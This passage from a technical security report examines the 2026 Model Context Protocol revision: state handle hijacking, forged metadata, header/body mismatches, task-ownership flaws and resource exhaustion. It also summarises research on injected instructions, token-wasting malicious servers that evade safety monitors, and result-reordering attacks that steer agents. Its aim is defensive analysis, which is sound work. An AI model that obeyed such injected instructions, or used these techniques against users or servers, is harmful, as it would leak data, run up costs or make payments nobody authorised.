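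| How the server is set up | Shared transport flaw | Shared server flaw |
|---|---|---|
| New transport and server objects for each request or session | No | No |
| Sessions, with one server object for all of them | No | Yes |
| No sessions; new transport for each request, but one server object | No | Yes |
| No sessions; one transport and one server object for everyone | Yes | Yes |

The advisory is inconsistent about the third arrangement. It calls the arrangement safe if tools only return results, but also explains that a result can go to the wrong transport if another client connects before the request arrives. Developers should therefore create new instances of both objects for each request.

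OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity 7.1. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a server reuses these objects incorrectly. Some servers will stop working after the upgrade until their developers fix the code, but they will no longer leak data silently.

Both flaws were most common on servers that ran without sessions. Removing sessions from the protocol therefore does not by itself keep clients apart.

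Asana, which makes project-management software, had a similar exposure in 2025. It confirmed in a quarterly report that a flaw in its MCP feature had potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users. UpGuard (2025), quoting the company's notice to customers, reports that Asana released its MCP server on 1 May, found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline, and notified potentially affected customers on 16 June. The exposed data could include other organisations' projects and tasks. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug, but Asana asked customers to look for data that was not theirs and delete it.

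The server came back on 17 June, according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which reproduces the company's status updates. Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. SANS NewsBites, a security newsletter, attributes the exposure to incomplete access control. Asana described the cause in its notices as a bug in the code but did not explain how the bug worked, so it is unclear whether session handling was involved.

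### Why MCP removed sessions

Alexander's proposal, SEP-2567, removed sessions from the 2026-07-28 revision. A separate proposal, SEP-2575, removed the handshake, which Model Context Protocol criticises for creating state that both sides had to maintain. The case for removing sessions is mainly about reliability, but some of the problems also affect security.

The older revisions did not define how long a session should last, so each client decided for itself. Suppose a server opens a web browser for each session:

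| Client | Starts a new session | What happens to the browser |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, and Claude.ai until shortly before the proposal | For every tool call | It disappears before the next call |
| Most desktop applications and code editors | When the application starts | Every conversation shares it until the application closes |
| Web clients, typically | When the page loads | It disappears when the user reloads the page |

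Almost no client resumed a session after a restart. A server's developer could not tell how a client would handle sessions, and a wrong guess could mix up two conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that instructions from one conversation can influence another if both share state through one server. For example, an accountant might open a supplier's malicious page in one conversation and find it still open in a second conversation about payroll.

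Sessions also made tool lists hard to cache. A server could change its list during a session, for example by adding a `query` tool after the model had called `connect_database`, so a client could not assume that a list from one session was valid in another. A host running 20 subagents (helper agents that each handle part of a task), each connected to the same 5 servers, would have to fetch 100 lists, compared with 5 if the lists did not depend on sessions.

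The third problem is that a session gives everything in it the same scope. In Alexander's example, several subagents shop for one order. They should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but with separate sessions they can't fill the same basket. With state handles, the main agent gives them all the same `basket_id`, and each creates its own `browser_id`.

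Alexander considered making sessions optional, but clients would not know in advance which servers used them, so they would still have to keep fetching every list. Under the new rules, the database server always lists `query`, which takes a `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns.

To find out how many servers the change would affect, Alexander surveyed a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, using a language model to classify the code:

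| Use of the session ID | Share of repositories | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None in the application's own code | 90.0% | Nothing |
| Standard code that matches sessions to transports | 3.5% | Adopt a version of the library that works without sessions |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% | Delete one setting |
| Storing application state | 2.5% | Use state handles or the user's identity |
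| Routing through a proxy or gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| Storing login data | 0.5% | Use a random value or the user's identity from the token |

Only 3.7% used the session ID for something that needed a real replacement. But the survey counts repositories, not users, and it does not include closed-source servers, such as those that many companies host. It also covers stdio servers, which never had session IDs but often keep state for as long as their process runs, so the 90% does not mean that nine in ten servers keep no state.

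The few gateways in the survey may be the hardest to change safely. Some start a separate local server process for each session, and now need another way to choose the process for each request. Alexander suggests choosing it based on the authenticated user. If a gateway chooses the wrong process, two users could share a process and its data.

The proposal also answers two objections to state handles. The first is that a server could delete its data when a session ended, whereas a model may fail to delete a basket. Alexander replies that real clients ended sessions at such arbitrary times that servers already relied on time limits. The second is that a model may copy a handle incorrectly or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation. Models already copy file paths and similar identifiers reliably, according to Alexander, but the host must preserve the handle when it shortens the conversation.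 A tool that lists the user's existing baskets can help the model recover a lost handle.

### Hijacking a state handle

Suppose the invoice server lets the accountant group several invoices into a payment batch. The `create_batch` tool returns a `batch_id`, and the model passes it to `add_invoice` and `pay_batch`. The guidance for the 2026-07-28 revision from Model Context Protocol describes *state handle hijacking*, which could work like this:

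1. The server creates a batch for the accountant and returns its handle in the tool result.
2. The attacker, who has an account on the same server, obtains or guesses the handle.
3. The attacker calls `add_invoice` with the accountant's handle and a fraudulent invoice.
4. The server does not check whose batch it is, and adds the invoice. The accountant later pays the whole batch.

State handles are easier to leak than session IDs because they appear in the conversation. They can end up in chat logs, in instructions to subagents or in text that a user copies to a colleague. Alexander argues that this increases exposure but does not create a new kind of vulnerability, since a leaked session ID could also give access.

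The server therefore has to check the caller's identity on every call. MCP forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing state under the user and the handle together. In Python, this could look as follows:

```python
import secrets, time

batches = {}

def create_batch(user):
    handle = "bat_" + secrets.token_urlsafe(16)
    batches[(user, handle)] = {"invoices": [],
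                               "expires": time.time() + 86400}
    return handle

def add_invoice(user, handle, invoice):
    batch = batches.get((user, handle))
    if batch is None:
        raise ValueError("No such batch")
    if time.time() > batch["expires"]:
        raise ValueError("This batch has expired; create a new one")
    batch["invoices"].append(invoice)
```

The server takes `user` from the access token it has just verified, never from the tool's arguments. If the attacker presents the accountant's handle, the server searches under the attacker's name and finds nothing. It returns the same error as for an invented handle, so the attacker doesn't learn that the batch exists. The accountant's model gets a specific message when the batch expires, as Alexander recommends, and can create a new one. A server that runs as several copies would keep the batches in a shared database.

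Storing state under the user's identity makes sharing harder. One of Alexander's arguments for handles is that a user can pass one to a colleague, but this server would reject the colleague's call. To allow sharing, it would need a list of the people who may use each batch. Alexander compares this to a Google Docs link, which identifies a document but opens it only for people with permission.

The check also does not separate two conversations or agents acting for the same user. An injected instruction could still get the accountant's own model to add a fraudulent invoice, because the call would carry the accountant's token.

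A server without authentication can't check who is using a handle, so anyone who obtains one can use it until it expires. Alexander therefore recommends giving handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

### How long it takes to guess a handle

An attacker who doesn't need a particular user's state can try random handles until one works. If each handle has *b* random bits, the average time in seconds is:

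```text
expected time = 2^b / (live handles × guesses per second)
```

The example handle in SEP-2567 is `bsk_a1b2c3`, which has six characters after the prefix. Six random characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, have 36^6 possible values, or about 2.18 billion. This corresponds to about 31 bits. If the server has 10,000 live handles and the attacker makes 1,000 guesses a second, the result is:

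```text
2,176,782,336 / (10,000 × 1,000) = about 218 seconds
```

At the same rate, longer handles take much longer to guess:

| Random part of the handle | Random bits | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lower-case letters or digits | 31 | 218 seconds |
| 8 lower-case letters or digits | 41 | 3.3 days |
| 12 lower-case letters or digits | 62 | 15,000 years |
| Version 4 UUID | 122 | 1.7 × 10^22 years |
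| 128 random bits | 128 | 1.1 × 10^24 years |

SEP-2567 gives a version 4 UUID, a standard format for random identifiers, as an example of a value with at least 128 bits of randomness. Six of the UUID's 128 bits are fixed, so only 122 are random, but that is still far more than an attacker could guess. The six-character handle in the proposal is only an illustration, but a developer who copies its format on a server without authentication would leave users' data exposed.

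The attack takes much longer when fewer handles are live. To find one particular user's six-character handle, the attacker would need about 25 days of random guessing, or half that if they never repeated a guess. A server can slow the attack by deleting old handles and limiting how often each caller may try. With a limit of one guess a second across all callers, finding any of the 10,000 handles would take 2.5 days on average. The server can avoid the problem entirely by using longer handles.

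The formula applies only if the handles are random. If they are sequential, an attacker who sees that the server issued batch 5001 can try 5002 next. The attacker in the oatpp-mcp case did not have to guess. Checking the caller's identity works even against an attacker who has the handle.

### Forged metadata

Clients can add fields of their own to a request's `_meta`, and nothing in the protocol signs any of them. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, warn that an attacker could add values such as these:

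```json
"_meta": {"tenant": "admin", "authenticated": true}
```

If the server uses these values to decide what the caller may do, one request could give the attacker another customer's data or an administrator's powers. Clients already used `_meta` under the 2025-11-25 revision, for example to request progress notifications, although Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai describe it as new. The newer revision gives servers more reason to read it, because it now contains information that the handshake used to provide.

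A developer could easily make this mistake behind a gateway. Suppose the gateway checks the accountant's login and adds the company's name to `_meta` for the server to use. If the gateway does not first remove any company name the client supplied, an attacker can choose the company. The server should take the user and company from a verified token instead.

Some operators used session IDs to group log entries. Alexander recommends grouping them by authenticated user or by an identifier for each request instead. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the newer revision also standardises fields in `_meta` for tracing a request through several systems. An attacker could reuse another request's trace identifier to confuse an investigation.

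### Headers that disagree with the body

Under the newer revision, an attacker can name one tool in a request's headers and another in its body:

```http
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: export_invoices

{"id": 9, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice": "881"}}}
```

Suppose the company's gateway lets junior staff export invoices but not pay them. If a request names the export action in its header and the payment action in its body, the gateway reads the header and allows it. A server that reads only the body then pays the invoice. The gateway would also log the request as an export, so anyone who checked the log later could miss the payment.

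The server has to reject a request whose headers don't match its body, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that this rule also covers headers that repeat tool arguments. Each server has to implement the check correctly, so a company that relies on its gateway should test the server by sending a mismatched request. The server should also check for itself whether the user may make payments. A server that supports only an older revision of the protocol has no reason to compare these headers with the body, so the gateway has to read the body instead.

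### Secrets copied into headers

To have the client copy a tool argument into a header, a server's developer marks it with `x-mcp-header` in the tool's input schema. For example, a gateway could use a region to send the request to the nearest data centre:

```json
"region": {"type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Region"}
```

The client then sends the value in the `Mcp-Param-Region` header. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a developer might mark an API key by mistake, and the key could end up in the logs of every system that handles the request.

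State handles can cause the same problem. A developer might copy `batch_id` into a header so that the gateway can route requests to the copy of the server that holds the batch. If the server checks the caller's identity, a handle found in a log is of little use to an attacker. On a server without authentication, anyone who can read the log could use the handle until it expires.

### Two verdicts on the change

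The maintainers present the removal of sessions mainly as a way to make servers easier to run. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol no longer requires operators to keep sending a client to the same copy of a server or to maintain a shared store of sessions. Servers that need state can use handles, as many web services already do. GitHub's server, for example, identifies a pull request by its number and checks who is making the request.

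Zavodchik and colleagues agree that the change removes session hijacking at the protocol level, but argue that it leaves developers to build security boundaries the protocol used to provide. They wrote before the final release, and Akamai sells protection for MCP servers.

Their criticism overstates how much protection sessions gave. The older rules already required servers to verify every request and barred them from treating a session ID as proof of identity, and even the official Python library failed to match sessions to users. The newer revision also includes specific instructions for developers on protecting handles.

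More developers now have to get ownership checks right. A session ID was part of the protocol, so one fix to a library could protect every server that used it. A state handle looks like any other text in a tool's arguments, so a library cannot identify it and check who owns it. SEP-2567 suggests that a later proposal could let servers mark which values are handles. Until then, each developer has to add the check to every tool that accepts a handle.

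## Notifications and long-running tasks

Some work continues after the request that started it. Paying a batch of 60 invoices might take an hour, and by then the accountant may have moved on to another subject or gone home. For such work, MCP provides notifications, which a server sends to tell the client that something has changed, and tasks, which let the client collect the result of a tool call later.

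### The notification stream

Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a server could send change notifications that the client had not asked for. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, they arrive only on a stream that the client opens, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes* explains. The client lists what it wants (`_meta` omitted):

```json
{"id": 20, "method": "subscriptions/listen", "params": {
   "notifications": {"toolsListChanged": true,
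                     "taskIds": ["tsk_example"]}}}
```

The server tags every notification on this stream with the request's `id`, here 20. Over stdio, all messages share one channel, so the client needs the tag to tell subscriptions apart. A malicious server can still send notifications the client did not request, and the client should discard them.

Most notifications contain little data. A notification that the tool list has changed does not include the new list, and a notification that a resource has changed gives only the resource's address. The client then fetches the new version, which is how a rug pull can reach the host. A task notification, by contrast, includes the whole task and any result.

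The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server send a final response to the original request before deliberately ending the stream. A stream that stops without that response has probably broken. The protocol's newer revision does not redeliver missed messages, so a client that reconnects should fetch the tool list again and check on its tasks.

### A task from creation to result

Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to pay the batch. The client declares in its request that it can handle tasks, and the server decides whether to create one. If it does, it replies in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies for the extension:

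```json
{"id": 12, "result": {
   "resultType": "task",
   "taskId": "tsk_example",
   "status": "working",
   "createdAt": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
   "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
   "ttlMs": 7200000,
   "pollIntervalMs": 5000}}
```

The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The client sends `tasks/get` with the task ID about every five seconds, as `pollIntervalMs` suggests. It can do this without involving the model.
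2. The server finds that one supplier has new bank details. It changes the status to `input_required` and includes a question in its next reply to `tasks/get`.
3. The client asks the accountant and sends the answer with `tasks/update`. The server continues, and the status returns to `working`.
4. When the server has finished, the status becomes `completed`, and the reply to `tasks/get` contains the result that the tool call would otherwise have returned.

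A `completed` task may still have failed. If the bank refuses the payments, the server reports this as an error inside the result, so the client has to read the result as well as the status.

The client can send `tasks/cancel` at any time, but the server only has to acknowledge the request. The overview in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* calls cancellation "cooperative". An accountant who notices a mistake and cancels a task that is making payments can't count on the payments stopping. The client may also discard its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, and the user might then never learn that the work went ahead. It is safer for the host to keep checking the task's status until the task has ended.

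The extension replaced the experimental tasks of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), and the two versions are not compatible:

| | Experimental tasks (2025-11-25) | Tasks extension (2026-07-28) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to create a task | The side that sends the request, if the other supports it | The server, if the client has declared support |
| Who can run a task | Client or server | Server only |
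| How the client gets the result | `tasks/result`, which waits until the work ends | `tasks/get` |
| Listing tasks | `tasks/list`, if the server supports it | Not available |
| Status after cancellation | `cancelled`, even if the work continues | May stay `working` and end as `completed` |

### Task IDs and their owners

A client with a task ID can read the task's result, respond to the server's requests for input, and ask to cancel the task. If the server doesn't check who is using the ID, another user who obtains it can do the same.

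MCP's official Python library had a flaw of this kind in its experimental task feature. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) explains that the library did not record which session had created each task. `tasks/list` returned everyone's tasks, so an attacker did not have to guess an ID to read other users' results, cancel their work or collect questions meant for them. The server deleted each question after delivering it, so the intended user never saw the ones an attacker collected.

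MITRE's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) rates the severity 7.6 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation the day after publication. The flaw affects versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1, but only on servers whose developers turned the feature on. Version 1.27.2 limits each session to its own tasks, but other clients can still use task IDs that a developer sets by hand.

The 2025-11-25 rules already required servers to tie tasks to the user's authorisation where possible, and recommended against offering `tasks/list` where it was not. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal for the extension, removed the method altogether because, with sessions gone, a server without logins can recognise a valid task ID but cannot work out which other IDs belong to the same caller. A client that loses an ID now has no standard way to find the task again, so clients should store task IDs on disk.

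Removing the list does not protect an ID that leaks, so the proposal also required servers to check, on every task request, that the client is allowed to access the task. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) found that this requirement was missing from the extension's published text, which repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word. Mindgard, a security company, believes the omission was accidental. It told the maintainers on 30 July 2026, two days after the release, according to the timeline in its *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026).

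The core protocol requires servers to ensure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties", which arguably covers tasks. Mindgard interprets that rule as covering whether a token was meant for the server, not which user owns what. Even if the rule does cover task ownership, a developer could easily miss the requirement because the official six-step guide to building a task server does not include an ownership check.

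Task IDs also leak easily over HTTP. The client has to copy the ID into the `Mcp-Name` header so that a gateway can route the request to the right copy of the server, and gateways often log headers. The server should therefore look up each task by both the verified user and the ID, as it would a state handle. It has to do the same for every ID in a `subscriptions/listen` request, or it may send one user's results to another as soon as they are ready.

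A server can hide whether another user's task exists by returning the same "task not found" error for that task as for one that doesn't exist. Mindgard recommends this and the repaired Python library does it, though Mindgard also argues that even careful servers will reveal whether a task exists, because the extension defines no error for a task that belongs to someone else.

### Starting expensive work and disconnecting

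Under the newer revision, closing the stream cancels an ordinary call, but a task keeps running. An attacker could therefore mount a hit-and-run attack by starting demanding tasks with requests that take little effort to send, then disconnecting. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that such requests could easily exhaust a server's resources, but they do not report a test or a real case.

Suppose that each task takes one worker process 10 minutes, that the server has 20 workers at $0.30 an hour each, and that an attacker sends 10 requests a second for one minute:

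```text
tasks created:    10 × 60 = 600
work:             600 × 10 minutes = 100 worker-hours
time to finish:   100 / 20 workers = 5 hours
cost:             100 × $0.30 = $30
```

The operator loses only $30, but anyone else who starts a task may have to wait five hours. A quota of three running tasks per user changes this, provided that the server rejects further requests instead of queuing them:

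| Quota | Workers the attacker can occupy | Workers left for others | Attacker's tasks in five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 600 |
| Three tasks per user | 3 | 17 | At most 90 |
| Three tasks per user, but the attacker has seven accounts | 20 | 0 | 600 |

A per-user task quota works only if accounts are hard to obtain. A server without authentication cannot tell users apart, so it has to limit the total number of tasks instead. This limit protects the server from overload, but a single attacker can still fill it.

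The 2025-11-25 rules recommend limits on how many tasks each client may run and how long the server keeps them. The retention limit, called `ttlMs` in the extension, sets when the server may discard a task but does not necessarily stop the work, so the server also needs a limit on running time.

### Tool calls that waste the model's tokens

Resource attacks can also go the other way, with a malicious server driving up the user's costs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured an attack that does not need the Tasks extension:

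1. The server presents a simple tool as a procedure with several steps, each of which requires a long list of values as an argument.
2. The model writes the list and calls the tool. The server replies that the work is progressing and asks for the next step. If the model shortens the list, the server asks for a complete one.
3. After the last step, the server returns the genuine result.

The user gets the right answer but pays for everything the model wrote on the way. The researchers turned tools from two benchmarks into 185 MCP servers and ran 464 queries on six models, using an automated search to refine the server's wording. They also measured how much the attack slowed other work on the same machine. On the first benchmark, ToolBench, they found:

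| Model | Output tokens per query, normal | Output tokens per query, under attack | Increase | Slowdown of other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 45% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 65% |

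The paper's headline figure, a 658-fold increase, comes from Mistral Large on the second benchmark, where the output grew from 87 to 57,255 tokens. The multiple is high because the normal answer was so short, and 57,255 tokens was the smallest total of any attacked model. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the query would cost about 57 cents, so an attacker would need many queries to run up a large bill.

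The attack produced both the long chain and a correct answer in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Models that monitored the exchange for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because nothing in them looked harmful. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the resources the attack consumed, but it tended to use whatever the caps allowed. A host can set tighter caps for tools that normally need only one call. Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent with one tool per query, so the figures may differ for commercial products and newer models.

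### Permission withdrawn during a task

Suppose the accountant starts the payments at 9:00 and loses the right to make them at 9:20. The server checked the access token when the request arrived, but it is now paying the invoices with its own credentials at the bank. The extension does not require it to stop. Withdrawing access can make matters worse, because the server will now also reject the accountant's `tasks/cancel` request. Mindgard found this gap by reading the rules, not from an incident.

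Mindgard recommends that a task should not outlive the credential that started it. This is simple, but access tokens are often short-lived, so a two-hour task could fail just because its token expired after one hour. A server can avoid this by checking whether the user still has permission, regardless of whether the original token is still valid. It should do so before each action that changes something:

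```python
def pay_batch(task):
    for invoice in task.invoices:
        if task.cancel_requested or not may_pay(task.user, invoice):
            return stop_and_report(task)
        bank.pay(invoice)
```

With this loop, an administrator who withdraws permission after 20 payments stops the other 40, except for one that may already be under way. If the server checked permission only at the start, all 60 would go through. Stopping the task does not undo the earlier payments, so the server has to report which invoices it paid. Each check takes time and depends on the permission system being available. For a task that only reads data, a check every few minutes and another before the server releases the result may be enough.

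### Results that arrive late

A host may let the model do other work while a task runs. The result then enters a conversation that may have changed since the user made the request. For example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The accountant asks for a summary of suppliers' messages, and the server starts a task. The conversation contains no private data. |
| 9:20 | The accountant asks an unrelated question, and the model reads the customer list. |
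| 9:30 | The accountant leaves the desk. |
| 9:40 | The summary arrives with a supplier's hidden instruction to e-mail the customer list. |

The host could reasonably have treated the task as safe at 9:00, but by 9:40 the conversation contains data worth stealing and the accountant is away. The host therefore has to judge the result by what the conversation contains when the result arrives. It can hold back any call that sends data out until the accountant returns, or show the accountant the result without giving it to the model. Either choice delays work that the accountant may have wanted to leave running overnight.

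Questions and status messages need the same care. A form that appears 40 minutes after the request should also name the task it belongs to, because the accountant may no longer remember starting it. The host may pass a task's status messages to the model, so instructions injected into them can reach the model before the task returns a result.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns that new inputs can change an agent's behaviour while it is still working on something else, and that an agent may act before a slower monitor can intervene. The paper does not measure either risk, so it is unclear whether a late injection succeeds more often than an immediate one. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests whether agents can switch between tasks while they wait for slow tools, but does not test whether they resist attacks.

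### Steering an agent with delays

An attacker may be able to influence an agent by reordering tool results, without changing any text. In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) tested agents that read each tool result as soon as it arrives. In one test, the agent chose between three tree-planting programmes after reading reports on fairness, heat, tree survival and cost. To steer it towards the programme that the fairness report favoured, the attacker moved that report from first to last.

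The researchers ran 30 trials with the normal order and 30 with the attacker's. In their four new tasks, the agents chose the attacker's option this often:

| Model | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% → 93% | 80% → 90% | 3% → 3% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 47% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
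| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% → 90% | 13% → 67% | 93% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

The same order did not work on every model, and it sometimes backfired. An attacker who could try all 24 orders of the tree-planting reports did better. The fixed order had no effect on Terra's rate, but the best order raised it from 0% to 60%.

Waiting for all the results and reading them in a fixed order stops the attacker from controlling the order, but the fixed order can introduce its own bias. With this defence, Gemini chose the attacker's option in 60% of trials, compared with 37% without an attack. The most reliable defence was to have the model summarise each result separately and then decide from the summaries in a fixed order. This kept every model at or below its no-attack rate except Terra, which rose from 0% to 3%. It also changed some of Gemini's choices when there was no attack.

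Moafi and Vashagh replayed the results in different orders instead of delaying real tools, and none of their tasks had a correct answer. They therefore showed that the order of results can change a decision, but not that someone can exploit this in a working product. For the tree-planting order, an attacker would need to delay only one report, by about 150 milliseconds in the simulation. The operator of the server that supplies the report could do that, and a much longer delay would look normal in a long-running task.

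### Repeated payments after a broken stream

Suppose the accountant pays a single invoice with an ordinary call. The server makes the payment, but the connection breaks before the client receives the result. Under the 2026-07-28 revision of Model Context Protocol, the client can't resume the stream and must send the call again with a new `id`. The new `id` doesn't identify the call as a repeat, so the server may pay twice.

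Deletions can go wrong in the same way. Deleting invoice 881 twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but a repeated call to "delete the latest draft" removes two drafts. These examples follow from the rule and are not reported incidents. An attacker who can interrupt the connection could cause such repeats deliberately, even if they cannot read the traffic.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a value that stays the same whenever a client repeats the same action. The receiving service stores the key with the outcome, and returns the stored outcome if the key arrives again. If the bank supports such keys, the invoice server can change one line of its payment loop:

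```python
bank.pay(invoice, idempotency_key=f"{task.company}:{invoice.id}")
```

Because the key identifies the invoice rather than the request, it also prevents a duplicate payment if the model calls the tool again by itself. The bank has to record the key before or together with the payment, or two copies of the request that arrive at the same moment could both go through. If the bank doesn't support keys, the invoice server has to check with the bank whether the first payment succeeded before trying again.

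Tasks make some repeated messages harmless. Once the client has the task ID, it can reconnect after a broken connection and send `tasks/get` again without changing anything. The server should also ignore a second answer to the same question. But if the connection breaks before the task ID arrives, the client sends the original call again and the server may start a second task. Without `tasks/list`, the client has no standard way to find the first task and cancel it.

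## Controls that span the whole connection

Most of the defences described so far protect one part of a connection, such as the command that starts a server or the arguments of a call. Others apply from launch to shutdown. An organisation can sign every message, send all traffic through a gateway, log what happens and follow a fixed procedure for closing a connection.

### Signing every message

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, protects messages on their way between two machines. It does not protect them on a machine that decrypts them in the middle, such as a gateway, and it says nothing about which MCP features a server may use. AttestMCP, the extension that Maloyan and Namiot propose, puts protection inside the messages:

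| Part | How it works | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability certificate | An authority signs a statement of the server's identity and the features it may use | A server that uses features nobody granted it |
| Keyed hash | The sender adds an HMAC calculated from the message | Someone who alters a message |
| Timestamp and nonce | The client rejects messages older than 30 seconds and any nonce (a random value for one use) that it has already received | Someone who sends a copied message again |
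| Origin tag | Each sampling request names the server that wrote it | A server that passes its text off as the user's |
| Pinning | Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client warns the user if they are ever missing | Someone who strips the credentials to force a downgrade |

Companies that make hosts would run the certificate authorities and recognise each other's certificates. AttestMCP also prompts the user before data passes from one server to another.

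The nonce check blocks copied messages but not legitimate retries. If the accountant's client resends a payment request after the connection breaks, the new message has a new nonce, so the server still needs an idempotency key to recognize the retry. The paper describes the nonce check only for clients, so a server would need its own check to reject a copied payment request.

### What the AttestMCP results measure

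Maloyan and Namiot reran their attack scenarios with AttestMCP added to the client:

| Attack | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a data source | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client checked the certificate from scratch, and 2.4 milliseconds when it could rely on a recent check. Messages on a long-lived connection would mostly have the shorter delay. Both delays are small compared with the half-second or more that a model takes to respond.

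The 8.7% figure is doubtful because it comes from a test that blocked all data passing between servers. With AttestMCP's default, which asks the user, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded. If the four types of attack counted equally, using 31.7% would raise the average success rate from 13.2% to 18.9%.

It is also unclear how much the signatures contributed, because Maloyan and Namiot did not test the parts of AttestMCP separately. As with signed tool definitions, a valid signature shows who sent a message, not that its content is safe. If the genuine invoice server returns an invoice containing a supplier's hidden instruction, it signs that instruction too. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this, and also that a certified server can serve malicious content. Attacks through data sources still fell by more than half in their test, and the limits on data passing between servers may explain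 much of that drop.

Pinning cannot help when a user installs a malicious server for the first time, because the client has no earlier credentials to compare against. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of the 127 installation guides they surveyed had users run a package directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. AttestMCP would also be useful only if most servers adopted it. Otherwise, users would probably choose the mode that accepts unsigned servers with a warning.

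### Checking which code a remote server runs

Definition pinning cannot detect a change to a remote server's code if the operator leaves the tool definitions unchanged. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a measure that could detect such a change. Contributors to the document include employees of Google, IBM and Anthropic.

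The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates the program even from the machine's operator. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a measurement of the code it has loaded, and the client refuses to connect unless the measurement matches that of an approved version. The client must get the approved measurement from someone it trusts, and it needs a new one after every legitimate update. Attestation doesn't detect ordinary bugs in the approved code or malicious text that the server returns from a supplier.

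### What a gateway can enforce

A gateway is a proxy between an organisation's clients and its servers. Because requests and replies pass through it, it can check tokens, hide tools that the organisation has not approved, limit how often each user calls tools, and keep a central log.

The request headers of the 2026-07-28 revision let a gateway enforce simple rules without parsing the body:

| Header | Example of a rule |
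|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | Refuse revisions that the company no longer supports |
| `Mcp-Method` | Let clients list a new server's tools but not call them yet |
| `Mcp-Name` | Let only the finance team call `pay_invoice` |
| `Mcp-Param-Region` | Refuse calls that would send data to another region |

The gateway can rely on these headers only if the server rejects requests whose headers and body do not match. Tool descriptions and results are in the body of the server's reply, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot scan them for injected instructions.

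A network gateway misses local connections because stdio messages pass between two processes on the same machine. A company can have the host start a small proxy that forwards messages to the local server. But the server could still read files or contact the internet without going through the proxy, so it needs a sandbox too.

A gateway does not usually receive the conversation, so it cannot tell whether the accountant asked for an e-mail to a new address or a supplier's hidden instruction caused it. If the gateway stores credentials for many servers, an attacker who breaks into it can use them all. The NSA describes security proxies designed for MCP as immature and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

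### Seven gateways on the same attacks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, ran the same 450 tasks through seven gateways. Four of the gateways give the model the full list of tools. The other three give it a way to look for tools and reveal only those it finds. A third of the tasks contained an attack through a tool or through the data it returned. The table shows the average for each kind of gateway:

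| Model and agent software | Attack success, full list | Attack success, tools on demand | Ordinary tasks completed, full list | Ordinary tasks completed, tools on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 30.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 60.5% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 42.5% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.4 provides the fairest comparison because GPT-5.1 often failed to find the right tools on demand. With one gateway, GPT-5.1 finished only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks, and an agent that can't complete the user's task may not complete the attacker's either.

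Revealing tools on demand helped because the model often didn't load the poisoned tool, but it made no clear difference to attacks through returned data. The researchers ran each task only once. They also left the gateways in their default settings, so the results don't show what optional security filters could add.

### Attacks that use the expected tool

A rule about which tools an agent may call does not stop an attacker who wants the agent to call the right tool with the wrong values. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against such attacks, using 90 cases and five models. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that raises it to $1,074.99, and the agent calls the same refund tool for either amount.

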